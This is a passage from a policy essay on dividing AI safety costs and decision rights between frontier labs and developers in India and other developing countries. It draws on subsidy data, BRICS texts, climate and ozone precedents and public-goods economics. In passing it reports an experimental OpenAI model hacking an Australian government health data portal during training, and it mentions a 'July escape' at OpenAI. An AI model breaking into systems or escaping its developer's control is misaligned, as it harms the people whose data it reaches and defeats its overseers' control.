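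Public money has gone mostly to building models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis of the mission's computing subsidies up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for companies building foundation models accounted for ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion total, or 83%. Researchers and students received 0.8%. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan ask why India doesn't have hundreds of start-ups selling AI security and testing, given how much demand there should be. One reason may be that the largest subsidies go to companies building foundation models.

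Kumar's other statements are mostly about cost and independence. *Sarvam AI can train competitive models* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that in February he said the goal was to move from training a model to using it "at a population scale", and that a few companies could not keep the technology to themselves. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, he called the episode a good prompt for more people to see the need for sovereignty (Business Today, *'Don't confuse access with ownership'*, 2026). Two days later, after Sarvam had raised $300 million, his co-founder Vivek Raghavan made a similar case for India to invest in its own models, computing and talent (Business Today, *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*, 2026).

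Both founders benefit from this argument, since a government that wants sovereign AI is likely to buy it from Sarvam. The mission's support for the company, in money and computing, comes to ₹2.47 billion ($25 million to $30 million). BharatGen, the university consortium, depends on the state even more and probably has little room to depart from the ministry's position.

Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, gets no such benefit from a race to build larger models. He advised India not to wait for a global agreement to slow AI development, because he thinks one is unlikely. He also advised against matching the tens of billions of dollars that others spend on frontier models, and would put the money into basic research across many fields instead. If India followed this advice, it would stay behind the frontier by choice, without any agreement to pause.

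### What the BRICS leaders agreed

Nine days before the ministry's reply, India hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of eleven countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration. In its opening part, they ask for a larger role for developing countries in global decisions generally (*BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026)).

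Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes the main passage on AI, in which the leaders call for cooperation on "enhancing accessibility of AI resources while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". The same sentence covers energy efficiency, science, economic growth and risk reduction. In this passage, the leaders don't ask developers to run tests or hold back models, and they don't say who would pay for the safety they call for.

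The leaders also promised to carry out their 2025 statement on AI governance. In it, they put the United Nations at the centre and call for human oversight, transparency, accountability and fair access to the technology, according to ECNS's *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (2025). Governments could meet these aims in many ways, some of them very cheap.

The most practical commitments concern banks. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) describes annual cyber exercises and a channel for sharing information about security threats to the financial sector. These measures would help against attacks by AI agents, and they spread some of the cost of defence among the members, though the declaration does not present them as AI safety measures.

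In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), the Indian commentator Mithun MK complains that the BRICS leaders offered no restraint on frontier development while the companies doing it were warning that it had become reckless. The complaint about timing is a little unfair, because the declaration followed more than 400 meetings over the year and Amodei made his proposal in the same month as the summit. Negotiators had little time to add a response to it. They had more time, though, to consider the July letter in which employees of the leading laboratories asked for tools to pace AI.

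A text that needs every member's consent also can't show what each one wants. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier, so it would have given up far more than Brazil or Ethiopia by promising restraint. Some of the others might have accepted such a promise if China had.

### Four types of developing country

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue that developing countries are too different to act as one bloc on AI. Cai Cuihong is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Guan Hang is a doctoral student there. They sort countries into four main types by capability (computing, research, capital, skills and regulators) and by what each government mainly wants from AI policy.

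| Type | Examples | Capability | Main danger, according to Cai and Guan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Low to medium | Many policy documents but weak implementation |
| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Medium | Regional guidelines with little binding force |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia; South Africa on some issues | Medium to high | Conflict between speaking for developing countries and competing for themselves |
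| External-embedding | Pacific island states, Caribbean countries | Weak | Compliance costs that arrive before the ability to innovate |

Each type of government has a different reason to be wary of expensive safety duties. According to Cai and Guan, development-first governments fear that adopting costly rules too early will leave less room for innovation. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. External-embedding governments copy their rules from the EU or UNESCO, so they may impose European costs on companies that have barely started. Sovereignty-shaping governments have more choice, and mainly object to rules that others write.

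The report has a Chinese viewpoint. It treats China, like the United States and the EU, as a power whose rules reach developing countries, so it doesn't assign China to any of the four types. It also credits China with pioneering practical guidance for global AI governance. Cai and Guan classify the other countries more carefully. They require at least two kinds of hard data on capability, and they describe a country's type as its policy at one moment rather than a permanent identity.

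Kenya is drafting strict duties on AI providers, which is surprising for a government that supposedly puts development before compliance. It is probably doing so because most of the providers are foreign. Kenya can ask American and Chinese companies to test their models without adding much to the costs of its own start-ups, which mostly build on those models. If the providers raised their prices or left, the duties would hurt Kenyan users after all, and LaForge's warning about stifled start-ups in Nairobi would be more convincing.

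India is in a different position because its own companies train models. A broad duty on model developers would fall on Sarvam and BharatGen as well as on OpenAI, unless the law exempted small developers. This may explain India's reluctance better than its income does.

Brazil has fewer well-known developers to protect than India and is already legislating. Cai and Guan cite its G20 presidency as an example of how it can promote rules that favour development. These two policies are compatible, because a government can want firm duties for companies at home and still object when rich countries write them. South Africa is harder to classify, since Cai and Guan count it as sovereignty-shaping only on selected issues and say it may belong to other types on the rest.

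The United Arab Emirates belongs to the same type as India but has far more money per person. Cai and Guan call it a "capital-driven hub" and warn against treating it as typical of the Global South. The UAE government owns TII, so a safety duty on TII would mostly move public money from one budget to another. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres as well as AI systems, would have more to lose from a slowdown that reduced demand for computing. The cost of testing matters less to such a country than the risk of losing customers.

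### China and its open models

China's government offered access to AI at the summit. President Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models, MK reports. China will chair the group in 2027, according to Global Times' *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), so it will have the most influence over whether the next summit discusses restraint.

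The offer suits both sides because developing countries get models that no foreign government can switch off, and Chinese companies gain users without running servers for them. But it does nothing to slow frontier AI development. The American government cites China's progress as a reason not to slow down, so Amodei's last step, an agreement with authoritarian states, depends heavily on what the Chinese government would accept.

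Because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, the companies that run those models pay for monitoring, filtering and security after release. The developers pay for training and any tests before release. If DeepSeek promised to release its next model more slowly, the hosts of its current model, some of which are now in India, would still pay the safety costs of running it.

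### How far "not at the frontier" goes

On 16 November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs Sarvam's and other companies' models on chips in India. The catalogue includes models from Google and all four Chinese developers. Sarvam says it already handles more than 450 billion tokens a day through one DeepSeek model alone, according to Barik in *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*.

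GLM 5.3, one of the models in the catalogue, nearly matched Mistral Large 4 on Terminal-Bench. Sarvam can therefore sell an Indian customer a coding agent about as capable as Mistral's best, although it could not have trained one itself. India is well behind the frontier in training models, but its companies run models that are much closer to it.

| Activity in India | Main source of danger | Does "not at the frontier" remove the concern? |
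|---|---|---|
| Training a model well behind the leaders | Abilities that older foreign models mostly have already | Largely |
| Adapting a strong open-weight model | The original model, plus any safeguards that the changes weaken | Only in part |
| Hosting a strong open-weight model | Misuse by customers, accidents with agents, leaks of data | No |
| Connecting agents to banks, hospitals or ministries | Mistakes and attacks in the systems that the agents can reach | No |

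Hosting a model in India spares customers from sending their data to servers in China, but it does not change how the model behaves. A model that tends to write insecure code in certain situations will do so wherever it is hosted. Barik adds that software dependencies and access controls remain a concern.

Data can also leak from the companies that host AI models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets now sell prompts and responses from these hosts for about $1,000 a terabyte. The files can include passwords for code repositories and the network addresses of banks' central systems. India has no mature security standard for these hosts, so a bank that sends its questions to one may be relying on security that nobody has checked.

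The host also has powers the original developer gave up. Sarvam can record and filter its customers' requests and shut down an agent that misbehaves. It is often the last company that can intervene before harm occurs. Prashant Mali, a lawyer in Mumbai, says in Free Press Journal that Indian law is still unclear on how to divide liability among the developer, the company that deploys the model, the platform and the user. Until this is resolved, each can expect another to pay.

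Venkatesan's point about foreign firms also applies to hosting, but less strongly. A criminal whom Sarvam blocks can switch hosts or download the weights, but a bank whose agent deletes the wrong records doesn't want to escape monitoring and would probably welcome it. Safety duties on hosts would therefore do more to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks. Accidents alone could justify a cheap duty. If accidents cost Indian customers $50 million a year and monitoring prevented 40% of those losses for $5 million, it would save $20 million, four times its cost.

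Hosts compete on price, so one that spent more on monitoring could lose customers to one that didn't. Barik cites an engineer at Jarvislabs, an Indian competitor, who says that his company runs the same models as fast as Sarvam or faster, for less money. The revenue is also small. CIOL's *Sarvam AI Opens Token Factory to Run Global AI Models in India* gives an introductory price of ₹10 per million input tokens for Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model. At that price, 450 billion tokens a day would bring in about ₹1.6 billion a year, a little under $20 million. Even the cheapest kind of outside audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, would take roughly 2–3% of that. A rule that covered every host in India would at least stop them from undercutting one another by spending less on safety.

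Safety hardly came up in the public argument about Token Factory. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes anger that a champion of Indian independence was selling Chinese products. Sarvam's defenders answered that it needed the revenue, and that India could be sovereign by controlling the computers and the data even if the models came from abroad. This definition of sovereignty makes the host more important, which gives the government a stronger reason to ask what the host does about safety.

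American restrictions could increase this kind of hosting. Kumari reports that after some AI companies limited access to their models in India, the investor Aakrit Vaish said this could push Indian start-ups towards open-source models. If he is right, a restriction meant to improve security would move users to models that their developers can't monitor or withdraw.

### The critics who want India to ask for a pause

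A country with no reason to pause its own research can still have a strong reason to want others to pause. Mali says India may not be building frontier models "but India can certainly become the victim of one". Australia, which has no frontier developer either, has already been a victim. CNA reports that an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training. The critics are more worried about dangers to India than about the danger India might cause, which is what the ministry's answer addresses.

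Some members of the government share part of this worry. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, has called AI a double-edged sword and warned of cyberattacks, fraud and interference in elections. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, argues that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence.

MK makes the most specific proposal. He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary slowdown with a fixed review date. Frontier companies would give independent evaluators access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on which dangerous abilities would trigger more tests or a temporary halt, so they wouldn't have to define artificial general intelligence first. India would also ask for wider access, public computing and local-language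 systems, because otherwise a pause might preserve the American and Chinese lead.

The proposal would do India little harm. Its developers are far from any limit the talks would set, and Kumari notes that the country could use a period of slower frontier development to close gaps at home. Indian companies that rely on foreign models would get better ones later than they had hoped. The delay is probably acceptable to a government that worries mainly about low adoption, since businesses that have not yet adopted today's models lose little if the next ones arrive later.

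Persuading the countries that would have to slow down is harder. The American government opposes a halt, and India has no frontier laboratory of its own to pause in exchange. India would also have to accept that it could be inspected too. Evaluators who check training runs in Texas might reasonably ask to see the large data centres that Google, Amazon and Reliance are planning in India.

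## Rules for dividing the cost

India's IT ministry argues that the danger comes from frontier models, so India has no reason to hold back. California's legislators instead asked which companies could afford the heavier duties. Each argument implies a rule for dividing the cost, and a company like Mistral pays a great deal, a little or nothing depending on which rule is chosen.

### Five rules and the developers they favour

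The simplest rule is to give every developer the same duties. The EU comes close to this in its basic tier, where both a start-up and Google must adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content. Under equal duties, developers can't avoid obligations by staying below a threshold, but the largest companies have an advantage because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of their revenue.

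Duties can instead depend on what a model can do. The European Commission's power to designate strong models below its compute threshold works this way, and Mithun MK's proposed triggers for extra tests or a halt would too. This approach favors developers behind the frontier, whatever their size, so even a conglomerate would have no duties if its model were weak. A small laboratory with an unusually strong model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

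California's $500 million revenue test is based on ability to pay. Anthropic's June framework would also cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, because it counts research spending as well as revenue. Cohere and nearly all emerging-economy developers benefit from both versions, as does Mistral as long as its sales and research budget stay below the limits.

Under the "polluter pays" rule from environmental policy, each developer pays according to its contribution to the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the economic reason, which is that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on other people, arrives late or is hard to trace. A charge equal to the expected harm would correct this. The developer of a model with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage would owe $5 million a year. But if the estimate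 of that chance could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right charge could be anywhere from $500,000 to $50 million. India's ministry bases its argument on contribution to risk but has not proposed a charge. The rule favours developers of weak models and could be harsh on open-weight developers of strong ones, who can't withdraw a model after finding a fault.

Lawmakers can also exempt some developers for a fixed time. South Korea's promise of at least a year without most fines is a mild version that covers all developers. Grace periods suit companies that are growing fast. If a developer with $20 million in annual sales doubles them every year, it has $160 million after three years, and a $4 million safety cost falls from 20% of its revenue to 2.5%. For a developer that doesn't grow, the cost is still 20% of revenue after three years, and it will probably lobby for an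 extension.

### Splitting a $100 million testing facility

Suppose three developers with annual revenues of $20 billion, $400 million and $20 million share the cost of a $100 million testing facility. Equal shares would cost each of them $33.3 million, more than the smallest firm's annual revenue. Shares in proportion to revenue would cost each firm about 0.49% of its revenue, or $97.9 million, $2.0 million and $0.1 million.

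The other rows of the table depend on assumptions. For the capability rule, the two larger firms have models above the capability threshold and split the cost equally. For the risk rule, regulators attribute 90%, 9% and 1% of the danger to the three firms.

| Rule | Firm earning $20 billion | Firm earning $400 million | Firm earning $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33.3 million (0.17% of revenue) | $33.3 million (8.3%) | $33.3 million (167%) |
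| Capability | $50 million (0.25%) | $50 million (12.5%) | Nothing |
| Ability to pay (revenue) | $97.9 million (0.49%) | $2.0 million (0.49%) | $0.1 million (0.49%) |
| Contribution to risk | $90 million (0.45%) | $9 million (2.25%) | $1 million (5%) |
| Grace period for the two smaller firms | $100 million (0.5%) | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle firm does worst under the capability rule, because it pays as much as a frontier developer but has a fiftieth of the revenue. Mistral is in roughly this position if its models are in the EU's systemic-risk tier, although its actual costs in that tier are much lower.

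Exempting both smaller firms would cost the largest firm only $2.1 million more than splitting the cost by revenue would, or about 0.01% of its sales. The leading laboratories therefore have little financial reason to oppose exemptions. They have better reasons to oppose them on safety grounds and on competitive grounds, since an exempt rival can release models sooner.

Research spending is another possible measure of ability to pay. If the three firms spent $10 billion, $400 million and $200 million a year on AI research and divided the bill on that basis, the smallest would pay $1.9 million instead of $0.1 million. It could probably afford this, because a firm that spends ten times its sales on research must have substantial funding from investors.

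### Differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators also had to choose between dividing costs by ability and by contribution. In the 1992 UN climate convention, they adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but those with more capacity or more responsibility for the problem have greater ones. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied this principle by setting binding emission targets for developed countries only.

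Developing countries based their case on history, holding industrialised countries responsible for the greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere (Ray, 2022, *Common but Different Futures*). *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) instead emphasises capability, and treats the principle as an example of international law matching each state's duties to what it can do.

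Sharing costs according to each party's capacity to contribute, as in climate policy, suits AI better than sharing them according to historical responsibility. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, but a language model from 2020 endangers hardly anyone, so a developer's past models are a poor guide to the risk it creates now. The leading laboratories arguably started the AI race and published many of the methods that others copy. That might justify asking them to contribute to a fund, but it is a weak reason to let a later developer release a dangerous model untested.

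Ray wanted to revive the principle for AI's carbon footprint. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) applies it to safety. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. They propose assigning duties according to a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which presumably means how well its institutions can regulate AI. Leading developers would remain responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models. The report cites the climate convention and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents.

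The report doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get, which matters most for China. China could ask for lighter duties because of its income per person, but should carry some of the heaviest because of its technological capacity. The provision on leading developers would settle the question if it covered DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the report doesn't specify which companies it covers. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, three Chinese companies whose duties would depend on the answer.

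Civil-society groups also call for "common but differentiated responsibilities", but they use the phrase to ask for international support for locally led AI and a global facility that would give researchers in developing countries access to computing. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, describes a joint statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of groups from developing countries. They issued it for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The networks want differentiated responsibilities because, they argue, an unequal world economy holds back infrastructure and skills in poorer countries.

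Lean reports that the networks also want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. They do not ask for weaker safety rules, and the moratorium would also restrict governments in developing countries, which buy some of these systems. In this version of the principle, rich countries owe more support, but every country follows the same prohibitions.

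### The Montreal Protocol

The most developed precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 5 originally gave a developing country ten extra years to comply, provided it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Eligibility therefore depended on both a country's ability to pay and its contribution to the problem.

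Extra time was not enough for many governments. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes how developing countries hesitated to ratify the treaty because of the expense, so the parties created a fund. A draft of the founding decision, published by the UN Environment Programme, makes the contributions additional and limits the grants to "incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with the old chemicals and $12 million with safer ones, the incremental cost is $2 million.

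The Multilateral Fund pays to close or convert factories, set up national ozone offices, and train technicians and customs officers. Seven developed and seven developing countries govern it, and each group chooses its own members, according to UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. Developed countries must also transfer the safer technology on fair terms.

By 2023 the fund had paid out $3.6 billion and assisted 144 developing countries, according to the *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an environmental policy institute in Washington. Donors refill the fund every three years. IISD, a Canadian think tank, reports that the 2023 round was the largest until then, at just under $1 billion. In July 2026 the treaty's technical panel estimated that the fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to UNEP.

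The arrangement seems to have worked. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) finds that developing countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. The agency is a campaign group with no reason to overstate the fund's success, and it criticises the committee for leaving money unspent. The grants were not the only cause, since manufacturers also had substitutes to sell.

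An equivalent fund for AI need not be larger. If fifty emerging-economy developers each had $4 million a year in safety costs, covering them all would take $200 million a year, or $600 million over three years. Officials would have more trouble identifying which extra costs to pay for than they would at a refrigerator factory, because an AI developer could present ordinary quality testing as safety work.

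Donors would also have to keep paying after a change of government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that President Trump rescinded a 2023 order by President Biden that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. A fund that donors refill every three years could face similar reversals.

The ozone treaty's ten-year delay is a much worse fit for AI, where followers can be less than a year behind the leaders. A follower that reached a dangerous ability one year after the leader would have nine years to release it without safeguards. The delay was tolerable for ozone because the damage depends on the total amount of chemicals released, and countries that used little could add only a little.

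### When one exemption undoes the rest

The economics of military alliances shows that a group can tolerate a member contributing nothing when the result depends on total effort. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, whose forces protect both. Suppose that alone Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis three. As allies, Big Atlantis still buys ten. This gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought for itself, so in the simplest version of the model it buys none.

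NATO's spending in 1964 fitted this pattern fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal and Turkey, at 7.7% and 5.8%, were exceptions. The large members had reason to complain, but the alliance could still defend itself. Similarly, a shared testing facility would lose only $0.1 million of its $100 million if the smallest firm paid nothing.

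Other shared goods depend on whoever does least. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called these weakest-link goods. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, repeat his example of an island whose inhabitants each build part of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest part, however high the others have built theirs. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the efforts of three members, the protection they all get is:

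total effort: x₁ + x₂ + x₃

weakest link: the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

With efforts of 10, 10 and 0, the first formula gives 20 and the second gives zero.

The main objection to exemptions is that some AI safety resembles the sea wall, because it depends on the least protected model. Three developers might each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If two of them pay for safeguards, monitoring and security, but the third is exempt and publishes its weights without safeguards, a terrorist will download the third model. The other two developers' spending then buys almost no protection against that terrorist.

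Suppose three developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of a disastrous release if they take precautions and a 5% chance if they don't. If all three take precautions, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 0.3%. If one is exempt and takes none, the chance rises to about 5.2%, roughly 17 times as much.

The exemption may also weaken the developers it doesn't cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, and that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others have not. If some developers have weak safeguards, the others gain little by keeping theirs strong. The World Internet Conference favours differentiated duties but recognises this danger, which it calls the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave.

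This objection to exemptions is strong only when the exempt developer's model is dangerous. If the third developer's model were so limited that its chance of causing a disaster was 0.01% even without precautions, the total would be about 0.2%. BharatGen's current models are probably much closer to this case than to the earlier one.

Much of AI safety isn't a weakest-link good. Better security at OpenAI might have prevented the July escape regardless of what smaller developers did. Safety research is closer to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where the largest single effort counts, because one laboratory's discovery can protect everyone who adopts it. It makes sense for the richest developers to pay for most of that research, and a small firm that contributes nothing does little harm.

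Members of a weakest-link group also have less reason to shirk, because shirking lowers their own protection. Hirshleifer concluded that this reduces the usual shortage of public goods, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supported this. But an incentive to contribute doesn't help a developer that can't afford to, or that doubts the danger, as Mensch does. AI developers also don't know how much safety work is enough, and such uncertainty makes things worse. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty did more damage when the lowest contribution counted than when the total did, though non-binding pledges helped.

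### Paying for the weaker party

An alternative to exemption in the economic literature is to help the weaker member pay. Caparrós and Finus find that members of a weakest-link group don't need an agreement if they are equal, and that agreements among unequal members fail without payments between them. With such payments, inequality can make cooperation more stable, although the gains tend to be small when it does.

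Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, explain why a donor would pay out of self-interest. In their model, each country would like to spend a fraction *a* of its wealth on the shared good, but won't spend more than the other does because the excess would be wasted. Without aid:

level of the shared good = *a* × the poorer country's wealth

Suppose that *a* is 10%, the rich country has 109 units of wealth and the poor country has one. The table shows the model's predicted outcomes for no aid, cash aid that the poor country can spend as it likes, and in-kind aid that goes directly into the shared good.

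| Aid | Shared good | Left for the rich country's own use | Left for the poor country's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 108.9 | 0.9 |
| Cash (9 units) | 1 | 99 | 9 |
| In kind (5.45 units) | 5.45 | 98.1 | 1 |

Both countries are better off with either kind of aid than with none. The poor country would much rather have cash, but the rich country does best by giving in kind, because the poor country would spend nine-tenths of the cash on other things. Governments could easily have the same argument over AI, with donors offering a testing laboratory and recipients asking for money or computing power.

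Lei and colleagues then ran an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand. Pairs played thirty rounds and shared ten tokens, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The theory predicts that cash and aid in kind work equally well at the amounts the researchers chose. But aid in kind produced more of the shared good when the gap between partners was large, and cash produced more when it was small. Developers' revenues can differ by a factor of a thousand, which favours aid in kind, such as free testing. However, the experiment is limited evidence about governments because its subjects were students playing for about NZ$20.

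The kind of aid also matters because developers may use it to improve performance rather than safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies to competing developers that divide their resources between the two. It finds that the best developer to subsidise depends on how their risks combine and how much each cares about safety. If one developer thinks safety is trivial, subsidising its competitors is probably better. A careless developer could use a grant of computing to build a stronger model with the same poor safeguards, which is less likely if the grant covers only testing.

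Rules can also base a developer's safety duties on what its model can do and its share of the cost on what it can afford. Suppose the firm earning $20 million trains a model above the capability line and needs a $4 million safety programme. Like any other developer, it would have to complete the programme before release, but it might pay only $100,000, or 0.5% of its revenue. The firm earning $20 billion would pay the remaining $3.9 million, about 0.02% of its revenue. This answers the weakest-link objection because no dangerous model goes untested. It also means that a developer with a harmless model pays almost nothing.

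Such a subsidy would also encourage small firms to train dangerous models, knowing that others would pay for the precautions. The fund could reduce this problem by lending the money and collecting repayment once a firm's sales passed a set level. It would still need contributors. The largest laboratories would be paying to help competitors reach the market and would probably want a say in which tests the fund paid for.

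The largest fund now under discussion is the $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which the UN Secretary-General called for at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the proposal comes from a report on voluntary financing, and the fund would finance digital skills, data, affordable computing and inclusive "ecosystems". Its listed purposes do not include safety tests, although cheaper computing could help a developer like Sarvam train a model strong enough to need serious ones.

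## What share of decisions and access they ask for in return

A laboratory that pays for most of a shared fund will want a say in how the fund spends its money. Smaller developers and their governments also want something in return, even if they contribute only by following a rule. They ask for a vote on the rules, access to test results and accident reports, or guaranteed access to the strongest models. A country can have one of these without the others. For example, a bank in Nairobi can subscribe to an American model while the Kenyan government has no vote on when the company withdraws it and no right to see its safety tests.

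### Dividing the votes among three firms

In the example of the $100 million testing facility, contributions in proportion to revenue came to $97.9 million, $2.0 million and $0.1 million. The three firms also need a way to decide which tests the facility runs.

| Voting rule | Firm earning $20 billion | Firm earning $400 million | Firm earning $20 million | Who can carry a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
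| Votes follow money | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% | The largest firm alone |
| One vote each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Any two firms |
| Majority of both money and members | 97.9% of money, one member | 2.0% of money, one member | 0.1% of money, one member | The largest firm and one other |

If votes are proportional to contributions, the two smaller firms can never outvote the largest. It could fill the list with tests that its own models already pass, and the others would have paid $2.1 million for a competitor's standard. They would then have little reason to stay. If they left, the facility would lose little funding, but their models would go untested.

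If three firms have one vote each, the two smaller ones can control the whole budget while together paying about 2% of it. They could vote to double it, which would cost them another $2.1 million combined and the largest firm another $97.9 million. The largest firm would probably leave, because it could build its own facility for $100 million, only $2.1 million more than its original share. The other two would then have to pay nearly 24% of their annual sales to keep the shared facility open.

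A double majority is more stable. A decision would need the support of more than half the members and of members who paid more than half the money. The largest firm would need one ally, and the other two couldn't spend its money without its consent. The Montreal Protocol's fund, with its evenly split committee, uses a similar idea. The drawback is that if the firms deadlock over new tests, the old ones stay in force, and tests for AI go out of date quickly.

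### The Call for Control

Governments face the same problem without a budget to divide. On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland and Norway had launched together. The 22 signatories make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
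- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious accidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The signatories came from twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post lists the main absentees at launch as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The United States and China host the strongest developers. The home governments of Mistral, Sakana and Sarvam were also absent, while the home governments of Cohere and Black Forest Labs signed.

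France's absence probably did not mean it rejected the aims, since it convened a Security Council meeting on the same dangers two days later. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Mistral signed President Macron's own Paris Call in November. India's absence fits its government's position better, because at the UN that month its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

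Most of these governments risked little by signing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the Call doesn't propose a slowdown. A government could therefore sign it without taking Amodei's side. The compulsory tests would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies. Canada risked slightly more, because it is buying a stake in Cohere and the leaders did not define "frontier". If they later chose a low threshold, Cohere might have to pay for tests its own government had demanded.

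The first two demands are mostly about evidence. Kenya and South Africa stand to gain most from the second, since trusted evaluation would let them check foreign models without building their own large testing body. Only the third would give states a collective role in decisions. The leaders ask for states to meet when a model crosses a threshold, but don't specify what the states could do at that meeting. The signatories say only that stronger oversight must not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries.

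### What other governments asked for at the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The table lists some of the requests that Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

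| Government | Request | Main return |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape | Vote |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Vote |
| South Africa | An African stake in setting the rules | Vote |
| DR Congo | Support for the UN's AI dialogue and a fund to build skills and capacity | Vote and access |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access | Access |
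| South Korea | A Global AI Hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits | Access |
| Pakistan | No use of pacing as "a new form of gatekeeping" | Access |

None of these governments put test results first. One reason may be that many developing countries have few specialists, and a country needs them to use test results but not to benefit from a seat in a meeting.

Pakistan's position is the closest to a bargain. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but objected to a slowdown that let a few countries or companies control the technology. *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı* reports that in November Pakistan's UN ambassador told the Security Council that states must not use technological security as a pretext to block others' access. A frontier state that wanted Pakistan's support for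 a slowdown would presumably have to promise access in return.

South Africa and DR Congo also mentioned their minerals, cobalt in DR Congo's case. This claim to a share is based on what the AI industry needs from them instead of on the risks they face. Nigeria and Argentina rejected a bargain that put risk first. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia", and President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate before any harm occurs.

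### What each institution lets smaller states decide

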